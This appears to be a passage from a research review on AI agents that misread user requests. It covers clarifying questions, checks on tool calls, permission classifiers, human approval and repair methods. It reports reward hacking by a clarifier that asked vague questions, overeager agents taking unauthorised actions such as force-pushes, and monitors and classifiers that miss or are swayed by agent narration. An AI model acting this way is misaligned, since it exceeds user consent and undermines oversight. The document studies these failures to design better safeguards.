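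In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a reply can delay a long task, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, or to make choices that are easy to reverse. Claude should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

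Anthropic's advice is close to the ask-or-act rule and gives particular weight to the size of the loss. OpenAI's emphasis on intent supports a similar approach, because an instruction is only evidence of what the user wants. But a model can follow either document and still misread a request, because it asks only when the request seems ambiguous.

### The case against frequent questions

People use agents to save work, but answering an agent's questions is also work. If 95 of every 100 requests are clear and the agent asks needlessly on 16.8% of those, as GIST-CMTF did, the user has to answer about 16 needless questions. At 2 minutes each, that takes about 32 minutes. The delay can be much longer than the time it takes to answer, because an agent that asks a question just after its user goes to bed may do nothing until morning.

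Asking more questions can also make the agent perform worse. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges cluttered the conversation and distracted the agent. Clarification also spreads a request over several messages, which lowered performance in Laban's experiments.

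Asking too many questions may even weaken the protection that asking is meant to provide, because someone who has answered ten pointless questions is less likely to think carefully about the eleventh, which might be about a deletion.

On the other hand, TAI3's tests of underspecified requests show that agents often guess when they should ask. The better answer to both problems is to ask fewer, more specific questions, and only before actions that would be hard to undo.

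Simulated users probably make asking look more effective than it is in practice. Their goals are exactly defined, they reply at once, and they don't get impatient. In the GIST-CMTF test, a clarification supplies the missing goal or detail, whereas a real user's reply might be incomplete or introduce a new ambiguity.

Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifier with a simulated user so cooperative that a question like "Is there anything else?" prompted it to reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The clarifier learned to earn high rewards by repeatedly asking vague questions. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user for training, which answered such questions with "No, that's all." But they went back to the cooperative one for the final tests, so the reported success rates may still be too high.

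A simulated user can also make an agent look worse than it is. When an agent in NoisyToolBench asked a sensible question the researchers hadn't anticipated, the simulated user replied that no more information was available, whereas a real person would probably have answered.

There is very little evidence from real people. Wang and colleagues showed five of their volunteers the questions agents had asked about the volunteers' own instructions. On average, the volunteers rated the questions 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and helpfulness. But they rated them afterwards, when they weren't waiting for an agent to complete a task.

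## Tests of checks on tool calls during a run

A developer can also have a second program check each tool call before it runs and either allow or block it. The user hears about a call only when the check finds a problem, so this takes less of their time than answering questions. But the check can catch a misreading only if it compares the call with what the user asked for.

Comparing the call with the tool's format isn't enough, because all five of the shoe shop's calls were valid. Comparing it with the agent's plan fails if the plan already contains the misreading. In the table, one check uses the agent's plan, "Return the size 8, then buy a size 9", and the other uses the shopper's message, "Can you send back the blue shoes and get me a 9?"

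| Tool call | Compared with the agent's plan | Compared with the shopper's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `find_order` | Approve: finds the shoes to return | Approve: necessary either way |
| `create_return` | Approve: starts the return | Stop: she may want an exchange |
| `issue_refund` | Approve: matches the price paid | Stop: she didn't mention a refund |
| `search_item` | Approve: finds the size 9 | Approve: harmless either way |
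| `place_order` | Approve: completes the plan | Stop: an exchange needs no new $85 order |

The check that has only the plan approves everything, and it does so correctly, because each call does what the plan says.

Saeidi and colleagues publish a conversation in which something similar happens. A user asks an agent to send Frank a message, and the agent enters the sender's name as "User". A verifier passes the call because it follows the plan, and later passes the same call again. The mistake becomes apparent only when the tool reports that the sender or receiver doesn't exist and the agent asks for both names; the sender's is Grace. A check that looked for the source of each value would have found none for "User".

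Delegation can hide a misreading in the same way. Anthropic explains that when one agent gives a task to another, a check on the second agent receives the first agent's instruction instead of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the task. That would be the right time to catch faulty handoffs like the ten that Wang's team found.

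A simple rule can check a tool call without interpreting the request. For retail runs, Barke and colleagues check any call that cancels, returns, exchanges or modifies an order. The check looks for a message in which the agent described the action and its target, followed by one in which the user agreed. They use such checks to diagnose finished runs, but a shop could apply the same rule before each call. The shoe shop's agent would fail the check at `create_return`, regardless of what the shopper had meant.

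### Tracing a call back to the request

She and her colleagues adapt provenance analysis, a method from database research for tracing where a piece of data came from. A tool call passes only if there is evidence for it in the agent's context, which consists of the user's request, the tools' documentation, and the earlier calls with their results. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, uses an LLM to test each call in three stages and blocks it at the first stage it fails.

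| Stage | Condition for passing | Example of a misaligned call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | The tool suits a subtask that helps with the request | Sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request it |
| Arguments | The values come from the request or earlier results and suit the subtask | Sending $300 when the user said $30 |
| Interpretation | No other call fits equally well | Paying a ticket when the user said to "handle" it |

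A value doesn't have to appear word for word. For example, an agent can justify a payment of $1,700 from a message that mentions two months' rent at $850 a month. The system doesn't check calls to tools that only look things up, or arguments that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the text of an email. It therefore wouldn't detect an error in the text of a reply to the landlord.

In the interpretation stage, the LLM doesn't see the proposed call. It works out which calls the context supports, and if it finds more than one, the system blocks the agent's choice. Hiding the call makes the LLM less likely to invent a justification for it.

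In the shoe shop example, the result depends on how the agent words its current subtask, which the system takes from the agent's plan. If the subtask is "deal with the wrong size", a return and an exchange both fit, and the system should block `create_return`. If it is "return the blue shoes", an exchange doesn't fit, and the return may look like the only option. She and her colleagues acknowledge that a call can pass when the plan itself is wrong. They considered having the system write its own plan, but this would take longer, and the new plan could also be wrong or conflict with a good plan from the agent.

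The tool stage has a related gap. By definition, the subtask must help with the user's request, but the software checks only that the tool suits the subtask. If the agent plans to "send Daniel $30", the money-transfer tool suits the plan and both the name and the amount come from the request, so only the interpretation stage could stop the payment.

The researchers tested the system with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench supplied requests with missing information, and WorkBench supplied office tasks with known correct actions. They compared the system with a prompt that only asked whether the call was misaligned, and with a single prompt that explained the provenance criteria.

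| Result, averaged over 11 models | Simple prompt | Provenance prompt | Three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of 148 misaligned runs (Agent-SafetyBench) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Missed, of 62 misaligned runs (WorkBench) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Stopped, of 34 aligned runs (Agent-SafetyBench) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Stopped, of 326 successful runs (WorkBench) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

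The three stages work very well on requests with missing information, which the interpretation stage is meant to handle. Much of the gain comes from the criteria alone, since the single provenance prompt already cuts misses by two-thirds.

On WorkBench, the gain is smaller and doesn't extend to every strong model. With GPT-5 as the checker, the three stages stopped far fewer successful runs than the simple prompt (13.2% against 45.2%) but missed more misaligned runs (7.4% against 2.3%).

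The rise in false alarms on aligned runs, from 10.9% to 14.5%, is not statistically significant. With only 34 such runs, the rise amounts to about one extra run, so the test could easily have missed a real increase. The runs were short, averaging just over two steps. The recordings contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed each plan from the context and the call, which probably makes the plans fit the calls better than an agent's own plans would.

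False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most requests are clear. If an agent misreads 5% of requests and the check performs as it did on Agent-SafetyBench, then out of 100 requests the check would stop about 5 that the agent misread and 14 that it read correctly. Only about a quarter of the alarms would be right.

What happens after an alarm then decides whether the check is worth having. If every false alarm ended the run, the earlier formula, 1 − *q*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *q*)*r*, would give

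1 − 0.05 × 0.021 − 0.95 × 0.145 ≈ 0.86

That is worse than the 0.95 the agent would achieve with no check. If a false alarm led only to a short question, *r* would be close to zero and success could rise above 0.99, provided the answer cleared up every misreading the check caught.

### Suppressing calls that vary

*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that looks for uncertainty instead of evidence. The agent's model writes the tool call two to five times from the same input. A small classifier then measures how much the versions differ and estimates whether they are reliable. If the estimated uncertainty is above a threshold, the filter replaces the call with "I don't know."

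The classifier can use the text of the calls alone, or the text together with the model's token probabilities and internal state. Broecker and colleagues trained it on new questions that GPT-4.1 mini wrote to match existing BFCL answers, and chose the threshold that gave the filter its best score on the training data.

Their score counts an abstention as zero and a wrong call as a loss:

score = (correct calls − wrong calls) / all calls

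A set of repeated calls counts as correct only if every version is correct. On 10,000 synthetic requests from the APIGen dataset, the filter raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.342 to 0.541. When the filter used only the text of the calls, which is all that some commercial models provide, the score was 0.453.

The researchers don't report what share of wrong calls the filter caught or how many correct ones it suppressed, but the scores put limits on both. If the model always made a call, a score of 0.342 means that about 67 of every 100 calls were correct and 33 were wrong. Suppressing a wrong call adds 0.01 to the score, and suppressing a correct one subtracts 0.01. The filter raised the score by 0.20, so it must have suppressed about 20 more wrong calls than correct ones. It could have caught 20 wrong calls and suppressed no correct ones, or caught all 33 and suppressed 13 correct ones.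 It therefore caught between 60 and 100% of the wrong calls and suppressed between 0 and 19% of the correct ones.

Like a majority vote, the filter can't detect a misreading that the model repeats every time. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to average a list of decimal numbers, but all five versions of its call were for a list of whole numbers.

The filter can also treat a difference in formatting as uncertainty and suppress a correct call because the model wrote `3x^2` once and `3*x^2` the next time. Broecker and colleagues suggest converting such values to a standard form first. They tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may repeat their mistakes more consistently.

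### Watching the start of a run

A monitor can check everything the agent has done so far instead of a single call. Zhao and colleagues tested one on the coding runs in which they had marked the decisive errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and had it judge whether the agent could no longer recover.

The test used 2,659 partial runs, cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor received either the task's name alone or its name and core requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time (precision). But it flagged only 18.2% of the partial runs that were already past recovery when given the name alone, and only 28.8% when also given the requirements (recall).

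The alarms also came too late to prevent most failures. The median lead time was zero, so a typical alarm came just as the run reached the point where it could no longer recover. The monitor flagged only 3.7 to 8.7% of failures before that point. Its precision would probably be lower in ordinary use if fewer than half of the runs failed.

The requirements helped with some causes of failure much more than others.

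| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name | Recall with the requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

Without the requirements, the monitor had only 3% recall for agents that ignored one of them. This is about the same as its false-alarm rate of 2 to 3% on the early parts of successful runs. A run that serves the wrong goal can look normal when the monitor isn't given the right one.

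This supports checking calls against the user's request, but it doesn't directly test misread requests. An agent may ignore a requirement without having misunderstood it, and the list of requirements helped almost as much with capability gaps. The requirements also came from tasks that people had written out carefully. In the shoe shop, a monitor would have to derive them from the shopper's one ambiguous sentence, and it might misread that sentence as a return request, as the agent did. Even with the correct requirements, the monitor tested missed 78% of the failures in which the agent had ignored one.

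### Judging what the user agreed to

Whether a call is acceptable often depends on permission, so the same refund can be right for one shopper and wrong for another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping each operation and its arguments the same and changing only the evidence that someone had authorised it. For example, a manager might have delegated the power to issue refunds, or delegated it and then withdrawn it.

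The test had 80 authorised cases and 80 forbidden ones. Two of the eight guardrails, based on Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, classified all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, which detects harmful content, approved every authorised operation but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It could not tell the two kinds apart because the operations looked equally harmless.

Jing and colleagues also found that a guardrail can block a call without recognising a problem. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers contained no usable decision, and the guardrail blocked the operation each time. Someone who counted only the forbidden operations it stopped would have thought it was working well.

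The perfect scores show that models can judge permission when a policy and a record spell it out, but an ordinary request is usually much less explicit. Anthropic tested Claude Code's action classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. It let 17% through. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

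With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated requests such as "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. It also sometimes took approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

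A version of the classifier that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's own messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks how the agent described its actions may have influenced the classifier's decision.

Because the classifier doesn't receive the tool results, it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one the agent made up. The provenance check by She uses those results to trace where arguments came from, which exposes it to any hostile instructions in the results.

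The classifier does much worse when requests are deliberately vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it let through 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. They caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

Recent models still make errors that such checks could catch. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested.

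A check can also misjudge a call even when it interprets the request correctly, because a command's text doesn't always reveal its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to delete old build files and recompile. The command `make clean && make` does that in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project has its own definition of "clean". Their system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project. An LLM then compares the command's effects with the user's request, and the system undoes the changes if the command did more than the user asked.

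On tasks where a tool contained hidden harmful behaviour, 7.8% of runs with this system ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. It blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks where the tool was safe. But it can undo only what happens inside the copy, so it couldn't take back a refund or an email.

### When people do the checking

An alternative to an automatic check is asking the user to approve each call. When Anthropic introduced its classifier, users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The rate had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them.

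An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

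The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so human review added almost nothing. They may have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would not have affected them. The commands were also dangerous in themselves, whereas a misread request often leads to a harmless-looking call such as `create_return`, which only someone who knows what the shopper wanted could recognise as wrong.

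Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

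People examine plans much more critically than single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably changes of mind or minor corrections, so 39% isn't the rate at which Claude Code misread requests. But the difference suggests that a user is more likely to object to "I'll refund the size 8 and order a new pair" than to a prompt for `issue_refund`.

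### Replacing the mistaken reading

Stopping a wrong call doesn't correct the misreading that led to it. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and told to find a safer way. That works for an agent that read the goal correctly but went too far. The shoe shop's agent misread the request, so it would look for a safer way to return the shoes, much as the teams in Wang's study made new plans that kept the old mistake.

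Such repairs can take up much of a run. In the coding study by Zhao and colleagues, agents in 24% of failed runs spent the rest of the run fixing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after the point of recovery and went on for a median of 21 more steps. Agents that recovered from an error typically needed only five steps to do so.

FAMA, a system by Saeidi and colleagues, tries to match the repair to the cause of an agent's failures. It first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks and collects the failed runs. Four LLM analysts then read each failed run, each looking for one type of error: broken rules, misread tool results, misinterpreted context or unfinished work. Another model checks their findings against the whole run, so that an error the agent later corrected isn't treated as the cause of the failure. FAMA then chooses the smallest set of helpers that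 should address the main causes and runs the agent again. The helpers add information to the agent's context before it decides what to do.

The paper's example of misinterpreted context is almost the same as the shoe shop's mistake, with an agent making a return when the user implicitly wanted an exchange. In the customer-service tests, FAMA most often recommended a memory of the user's recent messages and a helper that picks out the relevant rules. The memory keeps the user's words in the agent's context but doesn't interpret the request.

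The table gives the average success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks over five runs. ReAct is a standard method in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each call. IRMA is an earlier system that uses all the helpers every time.

| Agent's model | ReAct | Self-reflection | IRMA | FAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2% | 31.3% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.2% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 37.9% |
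| Qwen3-32B | 38.0% | 26.7% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.5% | 42.9% | 38.8% | 44.2% |

The diagnosis is useful mainly because it avoids unnecessary help. The two larger models did worse when given all the helpers, or when asked to reflect on their own work, than when given no helpers.

FAMA's gain over ReAct shrinks from 17 points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest. The helpers all ran on Qwen2.5-72B, so the smaller agents also had help from a stronger model. When the agent ran on that same model, the gain almost disappeared. FAMA also chose its helpers after analyzing failures on the same benchmark, and the paper doesn't report how many misread requests it fixed. The results are better evidence for using helpers selectively than for FAMA's ability to correct misreadings.

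FAMA doesn't repair a run in progress either. It changes the agent's helpers and starts a new run, which gives the agent another chance to read the request correctly. But Lee's estimated gain from restarting wouldn't apply to a request that the agent misreads every time.

To repair the shoe shop's run, the check would have to send the agent other possible meanings of the request. Instead of "refund blocked", it could return "The shopper may want an exchange. Ask her before refunding anything." ProvenanceGuard's interpretation stage is suited to this because it has already searched for other calls that fit.

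Once the shopper has answered, the agent's old note, "customer wants a return and a new pair", should also be removed from its working context, since blanking a model's earlier replies improved its tool calls in the experiment by Li's team. But the record of completed calls has to stay, because the agent has already created a return label. Without that record, it could set up the exchange and leave the shopper with an open return on the same shoes.
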